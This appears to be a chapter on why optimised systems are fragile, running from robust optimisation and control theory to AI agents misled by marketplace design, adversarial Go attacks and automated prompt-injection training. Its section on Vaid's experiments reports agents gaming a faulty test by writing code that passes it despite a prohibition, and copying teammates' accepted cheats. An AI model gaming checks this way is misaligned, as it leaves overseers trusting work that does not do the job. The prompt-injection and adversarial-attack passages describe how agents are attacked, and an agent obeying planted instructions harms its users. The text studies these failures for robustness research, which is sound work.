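The failures described so far came from evaluators that were badly wrong about some options, but a system can be brittle even when its evaluator is accurate about everything it measures. Spare time, spare capacity and tolerance for bad data all take resources, and if the score doesn't include them, a thorough search will usually find an option that lacks them. Engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained large neural networks, and their versions are easier to analyse.

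### Two plans that almost tie

If every option's score is within e of its true value, a system that picks the highest-scoring option loses at most 2e compared with picking the best one. The reasoning is the same as for the earlier limit on regret: the errors on those two options add up to at most 2e.

This limit covers only what the score measures. Suppose a hospital scores two plans for buying a drug by how much money they save. Plan A uses two suppliers and would really save £1,000,000 a year, while plan B uses one and would save £999,000. The estimates are accurate to within £1,000, so B may look better than A. If the hospital chooses B, it loses £1,000 of savings, which is within the £2,000 limit. But if a supplier goes bankrupt, plan A still provides half the drug and plan B provides none. Accurate estimates of savings don't limit this loss.

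Small errors in the scores hardly affect the highest score, since changing every score by at most e changes the highest by at most e. But when the top two options have nearly equal scores, small errors can change which one is chosen, even if the options have nothing else in common.

Better estimates wouldn't necessarily help. A second supplier usually costs money, so in many near-ties the plan without one saves slightly more, and a planner with perfect estimates of savings would always choose it in those cases. This is a small example of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimisation sacrifices whatever the proxy omits.

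### Why optimal solutions break their limits

Much industrial planning uses linear programs, which maximise a weighted sum, such as total profit, subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as total hours of labour. The best solution always meets at least one limit exactly, because otherwise doing slightly more of something profitable would improve it.

The most profitable load for a lorry that can carry 10,000 kilograms may weigh exactly 10,000 kilograms according to the data. If the recorded weights are slightly too high or too low at random, the real load will exceed the limit about half the time, though perhaps only by a kilogram. Errors matter much more when a limit applies to a small difference between large quantities. Suppose a factory must produce at least 10 more units of steam than it uses, and under the best plan it produces 100,000 units and uses 99,990. If it actually produces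 0.01 per cent less and uses 0.01 per cent more, the surplus of 10 becomes a deficit of about 10.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how often this happens on 90 problems from NETLIB, a well-known collection of linear programs. Their later survey, *Robust optimization* (2002), describes one of these problems, which has 1,000 variables and a constraint that a certain sum be at least 23.387405. The sum contains coefficients such as 8.598819, which probably describe real machines or processes that nobody has measured so precisely. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski allowed these coefficients to vary by 0.01 per cent, the standard optimal solution could fall short by about 105, or 450 per cent of the required amount. For such small errors to have this effect, the absolute values of the uncertain terms must add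 up to about a million, and the terms cancel almost completely only if the data are exactly right.

A study of 90 optimisation problems treated simple fractions and the coefficients of equations as exact, and changed the other numbers at random by up to 0.01 per cent. In 13 of the problems, the original optimal solution then broke some limit by more than 50 per cent, so the effect is common but not universal.

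Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then looked for solutions that would stay within every limit even if the coefficients were wrong by 0.1 per cent, ten times the error in the test. These solutions were never more than 1 per cent worse on the original objective, so the solver had returned fragile solutions that were only slightly better than much safer ones.

A safer design sometimes has to give up more performance on paper. In another example, they designed an antenna from 40 rings, choosing how much to amplify each one. The antenna needed a sensitivity between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as low as possible in the others. On paper, the optimal design had an unwanted sensitivity of 0.018. When they simulated 100 antennas whose amplification was wrong by up to 0.1 per cent, the unwanted sensitivity was between 97 and 536, which makes the design useless. A safer design had an unwanted sensitivity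 of 0.065 on paper, more than three times as high, but it stayed below 0.072 even with errors of 2 per cent.

### Doyle's counterexample

Control engineers design systems, such as autopilots, that measure a quantity and correct it when it strays. In a standard version of the problem, the system is linear, the disturbances and measurement errors are normally distributed, and the goal is to minimise the average of squared deviations plus squared effort. The optimal controller estimates the system's state from its noisy measurements, then responds as if the estimate were correct.

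An optimal controller that can measure the whole state exactly has a generous safety margin. The system will remain stable even if the controller's actions have half the effect that the model predicts, or many times that effect. In 1978 the control engineer John Doyle proved by a counterexample that no safety margin is guaranteed when the controller has to rely on noisy, partial measurements.

Doyle's system has two state variables, and the controller measures only one of them. Let m be the true effect of the controller's actions divided by the effect in its model, so m = 1 if the model is right. The system becomes unstable if m exceeds 1 + 1/(df), where f grows with the penalty on deviations and d with the assumed strength of the disturbances. If d and f are both 10,000, the system becomes unstable if m rises from 1 by just over one part in 100 million or falls by just over 0.01 per cent.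 In this example, penalising deviations more heavily or assuming stronger disturbances reduces the margin, although engineers had often thought that either would make a controller safer.

The controller really is optimal for its model. It fails because the objective gives no credit for working on a slightly different system.

Sigurd Skogestad, who works on process control, later re-examined the example in a letter to Doyle. He pointed out that the same method is now used almost everywhere as part of model predictive control, yet people rarely mention the problem. The example turned out to be worse than it looked, because an increase of about 6 per cent in the effect of the controller's actions makes the system unstable whatever penalty and disturbance strength the designer chooses.

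But Skogestad traced the problem to an unusual assumption, that a single disturbance affects both state variables at once. If the disturbance enters only where the controller acts, the margin can recover, though with ordinary settings the system still tolerated an increase of only 8 per cent. When Skogestad designed the controller for disturbances a million times as intense, the system tolerated a sixfold increase, and when he raised the intensity by another factor of a million, it tolerated a 167-fold increase. A much simpler controller, tuned by Skogestad's standard rule, tolerated any increase, and any decrease down to a third of the original value.

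This suggests that competent engineers can usually avoid the danger, although the letter doesn't establish how often they fail. They do so by giving up some optimality, since a controller designed for absurdly strong disturbances is not optimal for the ones it will meet. Doyle had suggested something similar in 1978.

In Skogestad's figures, one margin also shrinks as another grows. With exact measurements, multiplying the penalty on deviations by a million let the controller tolerate a far greater loss of effect, but reduced the longest delay it could tolerate from 0.27 seconds to 0.0016 seconds.

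### When a wrong model does little harm

Optimising for a slightly wrong model can also be safe. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied the simplest approach to controlling an unknown linear system: fit a model to data, then use the optimal controller for that model as if it were exactly right. They proved that if the model's error ε is small enough, the extra cost is at most proportional to ε², so halving the error cuts the guaranteed limit on the extra cost to a quarter. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

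A smooth curve is almost flat at its lowest point, so small changes from the best setting do little harm. If a controller with setting k has a loss of 1 + (k − 3)², the best setting is 3, and a setting of 3.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss. But when the best solution sits on a limit, even a small step in the wrong direction violates that limit.

An earlier method that allows for model error guarantees that the extra cost is at most proportional to the error, ε, so its guarantee is weaker when ε is tiny. But it tolerates much larger errors before the system becomes unstable. Mania and colleagues conclude that caution is important when the model is moderately uncertain, and that ignoring the uncertainty works better when the model is very good.

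Their theorem also covers noisy, partial measurements like those in Doyle's example. The two results are compatible because how small the errors must be for the theorem to hold depends on the system, and in Doyle's example that limit can be arbitrarily small. The theorem does not cover non-linear systems, where an agent's errors may build up over many steps.

### Highly optimised tolerance

Doyle later worked with the physicist Jean Carlson on a general account of why well-designed systems can be both robust and fragile. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* uses a toy model of a forest on a square grid. Each cell holds a tree or is empty, and a spark burns down every tree connected to the one it hits. Sparks land more often in some places than in others. The yield is the share of cells that still have a tree after a spark lands.

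In a model forest planted one tree at a time, always where the expected yield would rise most, dense patches of trees formed with firebreaks between them. The firebreaks were concentrated where sparks were common, and the yield exceeded 0.9. But one extra tree in a firebreak lets a fire spread to the next patch. If sparks start to land evenly across the grid, the largest patches go from being the safest to being the most likely to burn. Such small changes don't affect the pattern of fires in a randomly planted forest, although its yield is much lower.

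In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle also analyse a simpler model with three ingredients: the probability of each kind of accident, the loss it causes, and the resources that limit the loss. Suppose a forest has two regions, and the next fire will start in the first with probability 0.99 and in the second with probability 0.01. The forester divides a fixed amount of protection between them in shares r₁ and r₂, and the loss from a fire is one divided by the share of the region where it starts. The expected loss is then 0.99/r₁ + 0.01/r₂.

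Moving protection from one region to the other stops helping when p/r² is the same in both, where p is a region's risk and r is its share of the protection. Each share should therefore be proportional to the square root of the risk, which gives the first region 91 per cent and the second 9 per cent. The expected loss is then 1.20, compared with 2.00 if the forester divides the protection equally. But if the risks become equal, the 91/9 split has an expected loss of 6.03, while the equal split still has one of 2.00. The equal split becomes better once the second region's risk rises above about 9 per cent.

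In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) found that competition can remove protection against rare events even when the risks stay the same. They simulated a population of up to 1,000 small forests that reproduced with random mutations and competed for space. Some forests, called "hares", were scored on the damage from a single spark in each generation. Others, called "tortoises", were scored on the average damage over all possible sparks. The hares lost their firebreaks in the corner where sparks seldom landed, which left room for more trees, and for long periods they took up nearly all the space. Then a spark would hit that corner and kill all but the 50 hares that the simulation protected. The tortoises survived because their score had included the damage from such sparks before any landed.

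It is less clear how much these models explain about real systems. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents the combination of robustness and fragility as inevitable in complex systems, not an accident of evolution or engineering, but Carlson and Doyle themselves stress that the forest model does not realistically represent any specific system. *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms* (Nayak, Salim and colleagues, 2008) analyses three models of how cells control their division, and reports that the fragile mechanisms are targets of drugs in cancer trials. This supports the idea that living systems have specific weak points, but it doesn't show that optimisation caused them. The NETLIB results also count against inevitability, since the safer solutions there were almost as good as the optimal ones. Fragility is unavoidable only when protecting against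 one danger means giving up something else that matters.

### Optimising for the worst case

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found their safer solutions using robust optimisation. The designer specifies a range of possible data, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the solution whose worst result across that range is best. If each recorded weight in the lorry example could be 1 per cent too low, the plan can load at most about 9,901 kilograms of recorded weight. When large terms cancel each other, the required safety margin grows with their size, so the method avoids solutions that depend on exact cancellation.

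Guarding against every error at once can be too cautious, because independent errors rarely all go the wrong way. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski therefore also use a margin based on the standard deviation of the total error. If the errors are normally distributed, a margin of 5.24 standard deviations keeps the chance of breaking a limit to about one in a million. They recommend this kind of margin only when there are strong reasons to think the errors are random and have light tails. With heavy-tailed errors, it could be far too small.

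If the forester in the two-region forest knows only that the second region's risk is between 1 and 5 per cent, the split that does best in the worst case gives that region 19 per cent of the protection instead of 9 per cent.

| Protection in each region | Expected loss if the second region's risk is 1% | If it is 5% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% and 9% (best for a risk of 1%) | 1.20 | 1.59 | 6.03 |
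| 81% and 19% (best worst case for 1–5%) | 1.27 | 1.44 | 3.29 |
| 50% and 50% (best worst case for any risk) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The cautious split increases the loss by 0.07 if the original estimate was right. It nearly halves the loss if the risks become equal, even though the forester never considered that case. But 3.29 is still much worse than 2.00, and the forester can be safe against every possible change only by ignoring the estimate.

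In realistic designs too, allowing for unexpected conditions can reduce performance only slightly. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a framework of bars to be as rigid as possible under one particular load. When a load only 1 per cent as large was applied in a different way, the framework's compliance (a measure of how much it gives way) was 17 times as high. A design that allowed for small extra loads was only 0.24 per cent more compliant under the original load.

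Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, changed the forest's objective in a different way. They noticed that maximising the average yield allows disastrous fires fairly often, even when the forester knows the risks exactly and builds every firebreak perfectly. They therefore penalised large losses more than in proportion to their size. This eliminated total losses and reduced the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion to risk. They expected the resulting forests to also cope better with faulty firebreaks and changed risks, because their largest patches are smaller, but they didn't test this. They also warned that the reduction in yield could be larger in other models.

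Optimising for robustness can produce a brittle design. *Robust, Fragile, or Optimal* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1997) gave examples of controllers that were designed to tolerate changes in the system they control but failed after tiny changes to their own coefficients. *Fragility problem revisited* (Moreira and Basilio) replied that the earlier paper's test was far too pessimistic. The test had suggested that one controller could tolerate changes of only about 10⁻¹³ per cent in its coefficients, when it could tolerate 6.58 per cent.

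However, another of the controllers really was fragile, and tolerated only changes of less than 0.04 per cent. Its designers had optimised it only to stay stable when the effect of its actions increased. Moreira and Basilio blame such failures on poorly chosen criteria, not on the optimisation method. But this is still the problem of optimising a proxy, because a measure of robustness omits any kind of change that the designer didn't think of.

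### Which results apply to learned systems

The near-tie argument applies to any system that picks the highest score, wherever the scores come from. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 versions of a program and keeps one that passes every test. If 50 versions pass, the tests give no reason to prefer a careful program to one that crashes on unusual inputs. The argument about limits also applies when an agent plans with a learned model. An agent that uses predicted journey times to schedule deliveries to arrive exactly on time will often be late, even if its predictions are right on average.

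Doyle's counterexample shows that being optimal for a model does not guarantee any safety margin, even when the model is a neural network, but it doesn't show that trained controllers usually have tiny margins. The reassuring result of Mania and colleagues doesn't extend to neural networks in general, because its proof depends on a linear system and a quadratic cost.

Highly optimised tolerance applies to neural networks mostly by analogy. Nobody has identified a fixed stock of protection that a network divides between common and rare situations, and the square-root rule depends on how losses fell with protection in the forest. A large network may also be able to handle both kinds of situation well without trading one off against the other. But mistakes in rare situations still barely raise the average error, so training puts little pressure on the network to correct them. The earlier classifier,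 which gained accuracy by relying on a faint measurement and became easy to fool, is a small example of the same effect.

Training a classifier on adversarial inputs is a form of robust optimisation in which the uncertainty set contains every small change an attacker might make to an image. The choice of set matters because a classifier that withstands any small change to the pixels may still fail in fog, which changes every pixel by far more than the set allows.

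## How small input changes and opponents mislead agents

An agent's mistake can do more harm than an image classifier's, because each action affects the situation in which the agent chooses the next one. If a classifier mistakes a dog in fog for a cat, the next photograph is no harder to classify. But a delivery robot that turns into the wrong corridor has to carry on from a place it may never have seen in training. A small change in what an agent sees can therefore have large effects even when nobody intends to mislead it, and an opponent can look for the changes that do the most harm.

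### How one mistake leads to others

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learn to copy an expert's actions. The simplest method treats each situation in the expert's record as an example labelled with the expert's action. Suppose the resulting program chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encountered. If its mistakes never led to situations the expert hadn't encountered, it would make about εT mistakes in a task of T steps. Ross and Bagnell found that the bound on its losses instead grows with T².

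The program can make its first mistake at any of the T steps. That mistake may lead to a situation that the expert never encountered, where the program has no examples to follow and may get every later step wrong. On average, about half the steps remain after the first mistake, so the expected number of mistakes can reach roughly εT²/2.

Suppose a program copies a human driver and errs once in 1,000 steps in the situations the driver encountered. Over 100 steps, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average if it recovers from each one immediately, but 4.9 if it errs at every step after its first mistake. Over 200 steps, the averages are 0.2 and 18.8, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the mistakes if the program can't recover. A test on the human driver's record would give an error rate of 0.1 per cent in both cases.

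One remedy is to let the program encounter the results of its own mistakes while it is still learning. In Ross and Bagnell's two methods, the expert controls the task at first and the program gradually takes over. Both methods worked better than simple copying in a kart-racing game and a version of Mario Bros. In later methods, the program acts and the expert specifies the right action for each situation the program reaches.

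Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that simple copying can also avoid the T² growth. They count the runs in which the program and the expert ever disagree, instead of the steps at which they disagree. The two act identically until they first disagree, so the share of runs with a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. If that share is 1 per cent, the program loses at most 1 per cent of the largest possible total reward, however badly it behaves afterwards.

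Foster and colleagues proved that longer tasks need not make a disagreement with the expert more likely if the program learns by minimising logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to what the expert did. Language models learn to predict text in the same way. If training chooses among k possible programs using n demonstrations, then with probability 1 − δ the lost reward is at most 8R ln(2k/δ)/n, where R is the largest possible total reward. With a million possible programs, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, this limit is 1.5 per cent of R, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If the agent can earn reward at every step, R grows with the number of steps, T, so the possible loss of reward grows in proportion to T, not T².

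For this result to hold, one of the possible programs must match the expert exactly, and the expert must always act the same way in the same situation. The program must also use the same parameters at every step, or the T² growth can return. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², unless single mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After adjusting for the larger total reward on long tasks, they found that programs copied the expert as well on long tasks as on short ones. The results for language generation were similar but less clear.

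The theorem assumes that some possible program matches the expert, which is often false in practice, for instance when a small model copies a much larger one. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies such learners, focusing on methods that let them practise in situations they reach themselves. The theorem also assumes that the world stays the same between the demonstrations and use, which is a strong assumption for an agent that works on other people's websites.

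### Shopping agents on websites that favour certain products

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's choices depend on how a website presents the options. They built nine imitation marketplaces, for things such as holiday lets, groceries and second-hand goods, and sent agents to buy from them. In each of the 52 tasks, exactly one product met all the user's requirements and was the best on every stated preference, so an agent could find the right answer without deciding which preference mattered more.

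Each marketplace had two versions, with the same products, prices and facts. One version used eight common selling techniques, including sponsored listings, rankings that bury some products, costs that appear late, preselected extras and low-stock warnings. None of them made a false claim about a product. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6 per cent of the time in the neutral version, but only 17.3 per cent of the time in the version with the selling techniques. Every family did worse, by 37 to 79 percentage points. Even the best of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0 to 53.8 per cent.

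These figures come from a deliberately hard test. The techniques always favoured products other than the best one, whereas a real marketplace will sometimes promote the product that suits the user. The score also counts only the best product as a success, so an agent that buys a laptop a few grams too heavy fails as completely as one that buys a terrible laptop. The experiment shows that presentation alone changed most of the agents' decisions, but the 61-point fall does not measure how much users would have lost.

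Li and colleagues also tested the techniques one at a time on the 20 tasks in their general store, where Sol always found the best product in the neutral version. Sponsored placement reduced its success to 63.3 per cent, biased ranking to 75.0 per cent and late costs to 83.3 per cent. All eight techniques together reduced it to 51.7 per cent. The reductions across all the separate tests add up to more than 85 points, compared with 48 for the combination, so several techniques probably mislead the agent in the same cases.

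After reading 200 records of agents at work, Li and colleagues identified three weaknesses, including a tendency to stop searching too early, and designed a test for each. When they moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the search results, the number of agents that looked at it rose only from 45 to all 60, but the number that bought it rose from 0 to 48. The product's position affected how agents judged it as well as whether they saw it.

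Stopping early is most harmful when there are many products. In a version of the store with 2,112 products on 88 pages, Sol at high reasoning effort found the best product in 90.0 per cent of neutral runs. With the selling techniques, it failed in all 50 runs, each time buying an acceptable product after looking only at the first page. Stopping at the first good option works well when the top results are a fair sample, but here the website controlled which products the agent saw first.

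Agents also add priorities that the user never stated. Li and colleagues gave Sol requests with two equally weighted preferences, such as low weight and long battery life for a laptop, and changed only which one came first. Of the products it had looked at, Sol bought the one best on preference A in 45 of 50 runs when A came first, and the one best on B in 41 of 50 when B came first. Its explanations described the first preference as the user's priority.

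Sol hadn't found the product that was best on both preferences in any of these runs, so it had to choose between products that were each best on one. Small changes can easily decide a near-tie like this. Following the order of the request is a defensible way to break the tie, but Sol treated this rule as the user's wish. It also stopped searching when a longer search would have made the compromise unnecessary.

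The remaining weakness is that agents commit to a purchase before they have established the facts. In 23 cases, an agent found the best product but rejected it because the agent had misread, forgotten or misjudged something, usually by confusing the listed price with the full price. To test this separately, Li and colleagues made the store show one product's full price only on that product's page. GPT-5.6 Terra, a less capable model than Sol, then made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 runs, each time buying that product.

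More reasoning helped a great deal in the ordinary store. With all eight techniques active, Sol's success rose from 51.7 per cent at low effort to 90.0 per cent at high effort. GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7 to 50.0 per cent at medium effort, but gained nothing more at high effort. Yet Sol at high effort failed every time in the large catalogue. Extra reasoning seems to have helped the agent compare the products it had found without making it search much further.

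Changing the agent's working procedure made it search further. Li and colleagues had Sol write down the user's request in a fixed form before browsing, and gave it a tool for checking its evidence before it bought anything. Its success rate in the large catalogue rose from zero to 80.0 per cent. When they only added similar advice to its instructions, it reached 13.3 per cent, although it worked for nearly as long. It reached 66.7 per cent with the checking tool alone and 6.7 per cent with the written request alone, which fits the diagnosis that Sol failed in the large catalogue mainly because it stopped early.

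The procedure did little for a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which reached only 4.2 per cent in the ordinary store. Further training raised this to 22.9 per cent. Part of that training used the remedy for compounding errors. The small model browsed by itself, and Sol provided the right action for each situation it reached, including those that followed its mistakes.

### One accepted cheat in a shared record

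Errors can also pass between the agents in a team. Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads also tested which features of a shared record cause agents to copy a cheat. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it rejected honest solutions and accepted cheats.

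Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because live teammates seem to have produced these records, and a team in which nobody had cheated may have been working on a problem where cheating was harder or less tempting. When Vaid planted the records and changed nothing else, a single accepted cheat still raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. It raised the rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

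Luna's starting rate of 44 per cent resulted from a small change. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone with the basic instructions. When Vaid added a true sentence explaining that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. They had not seen any examples of cheating, and the instructions still prohibited it.

Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, because it suggests that the rule doesn't really apply, or it may simply show agents a method that works. If it acts as permission, agents should copy the cheat less when they see that it was punished, and they did. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But most agents still copied it, which suggests that having a working example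 matters too.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one that the record had labelled as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission had a label, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds, but to only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Errors can therefore compound across a team as they do within a single agent's task. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated.

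The habit of cheating carried over to new problems within a conversation but largely disappeared when a new agent took over. Of the new agents given only the first agent's notes, 39 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent when the first agent had seen an empty record.

Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks that differences in training may partly explain this, but tested only one model from Anthropic. Another study that Vaid cites found the opposite ranking, with an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a single faulty test, so they may not represent other kinds of work.

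### An opponent that trains against the agent

An opponent that tries many strategies against an agent and keeps whatever works can do more damage than the shops in the CAVEAT study, which did not adapt to the agents, or Vaid's cheating teammates, who weren't trying to corrupt anyone. The best-known experiments with this kind of opponent use the board game Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

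In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. With 4,096 search steps per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

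Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played a great many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could also use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

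The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early and repeated the attack. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it because KataGo didn't detect the danger in time. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo used 10 million steps per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

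The adversary loses at Go even to amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals, so the adversary's success against KataGo can't come from general skill. It exploits a specific error in KataGo's judgement, much as the optimised gibberish exploited errors in a reward model. People have also learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

This result is surprising because self-play already provides an opponent that looks for weaknesses. In idealised versions of self-play, a program eventually learns a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo trained against copies of itself, which had the same blind spots. If neither copy detects that a ring is in danger, neither attacks it, so the training games provide little evidence of the mistake.

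### Three defences and why they failed

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three defences could remove the weakness. Go should be a favourable case for defence, because each player has a limited set of legal moves and the programs play far better than people. The ring attack is also simple enough that beginners can easily learn to defend against it.

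KataGo's developer had already tried one defence. From December 2022, a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent and later a few tenths of a per cent, began from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program, using only 8 per cent of the computing power spent on the defence, and its win rate rose from zero to 92 per cent. The new strategy was a slight variation on the old one. The defended program had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured. A different adversary, using a trick that didn't involve rings, won 91 per cent of games against the defended program when it used a moderate amount of search.

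The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but another round of adversary training still produced a successful attack, with about 26 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program. All the adversaries from these rounds used rings that differed only in details such as size and position. These differences hardly matter to a person, but KataGo seems to have learned a separate response to each variation.

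The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make them misjudge large groups of stones. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, the type of network that language models use, which doesn't have this limitation. It played at the level of top professionals but also lost to ring attacks, so the convolutional network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause.

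The table gives the results against programs that searched heavily.

| Go program | Search steps per move | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo trained on hand-written positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

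Training against attacks seems to have helped, since both programs that received it lost less often than the undefended KataGo, even when they searched much less. An entirely new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version at 512 search steps, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. These experiments are at least two years old, and later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. They suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or for alternatives to ordinary self-play.

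### Training language agents against automated attackers

OpenAI has since used far more computing power to find attacks on language models than earlier researchers used to find attacks on Go programs. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to carry out prompt injections, in which an attacker places instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. GPT-Red learned by attacking a varied group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. Its training took about as much computing power as OpenAI's main reinforcement learning runs for recent models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

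In a test on scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human experts had against an earlier model. When it attacked GPT-5.6, fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts succeeded, and each model since GPT-5.3 had resisted better than the one before. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, apart from one that the automatic grader had wrongly counted as a success. OpenAI had kept some kinds of task and attack out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these categories, and 89 per cent in the best one.

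In a smaller controlled experiment, models trained against an attacker that learned alongside them became more robust than models trained against fixed attackers, even on tests that neither group of models had seen. This fits the lesson from Go that defenders need varied and changing attacks. Wallace and colleagues still write that robustness "remains far from solved."

A 4 per cent attack success rate may still be too high for an agent that faces determined attackers. If each attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that resists one attack will often resist similar ones, and OpenAI's products have other safeguards that this test did not include. But an average over attempts is a poor guide to how well the best attack an opponent could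 find would work.

The Go experiments also used a harder test than this one. GPT-Red could revise its attacks after trying them on GPT-5.6, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, each defended program did well against the adversaries from its training but failed against one that trained further against the defended program itself. An equivalent test would train another attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 could hold up much better than the Go programs did, because OpenAI's training was much larger and more varied, but the 4 per cent figure isn't enough to establish that.

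### Whether capability closes the gap

Some theory supports the idea that more capable models are also more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that must learn a new task from a few examples in its input, when the tasks differ from those in its training. Under the worst task shift of size ρ, the model's expected loss is at most its ordinary loss plus C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N and a small remainder. In this bound, m measures the model's capacity, N is the number of examples, d is the number of quantities that define a task, and C₁ and C₂ are constants.

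The first added term shrinks as capacity grows, so a model with four times the capacity can tolerate about twice the shift for the same extra loss. The second term doesn't depend on capacity, so for a fixed number of examples, the bound guarantees this improvement only while that term is small. A very large model would also need more examples to tolerate larger shifts. Zhang and colleagues found that tolerance grew roughly as predicted in artificial tasks. Tests on 21 real language models showed the same general trend, but the largest had only 7 billion parameters.

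Experiments with agents in changing conditions give less clear results. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five language models play a game in which they collected keys and left through a door. The models saw only part of the board, with errors, and the rules and the reliability of their actions changed during play. GPT-5.2 won 48 per cent of games on the smallest board and 26 per cent on the largest. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that weaker models sometimes beat stronger ones. For example, the smaller GPT-5 mini won 30 per cent on the largest board. But each figure comes from 50 games, so GPT-5 mini won only two more games than GPT-5.2, which could easily be chance. GPT-5.2's decline also isn't purely a failure to adapt, because larger boards are harder in themselves.

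The shopping experiments provide better evidence that capability helps. With all the selling techniques active and low reasoning effort, the three GPT-5.6 models, from least to most capable, found the best product in 0, 11.7 and 51.7 per cent of runs. More reasoning raised the best result to 90.0 per cent. Three sizes of the older GPT-5 all scored zero, so size alone wasn't enough. When the obstacle is fixed, a more capable agent can recover most of what a less capable one loses, at least if it doesn't have to search through thousands of products.

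Greater capability may only make an agent's mistakes rarer, so an opponent that keeps searching can still find them. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake in one of every million situations an opponent could create. An opponent that tries situations at random needs about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of finding one. If a better agent makes such mistakes a tenth as often, the opponent needs ten times as many attempts. But an opponent that learns from its failures needs far fewer attempts than one that guesses, and once someone has found a mistake, every copy of the agent will repeat it.

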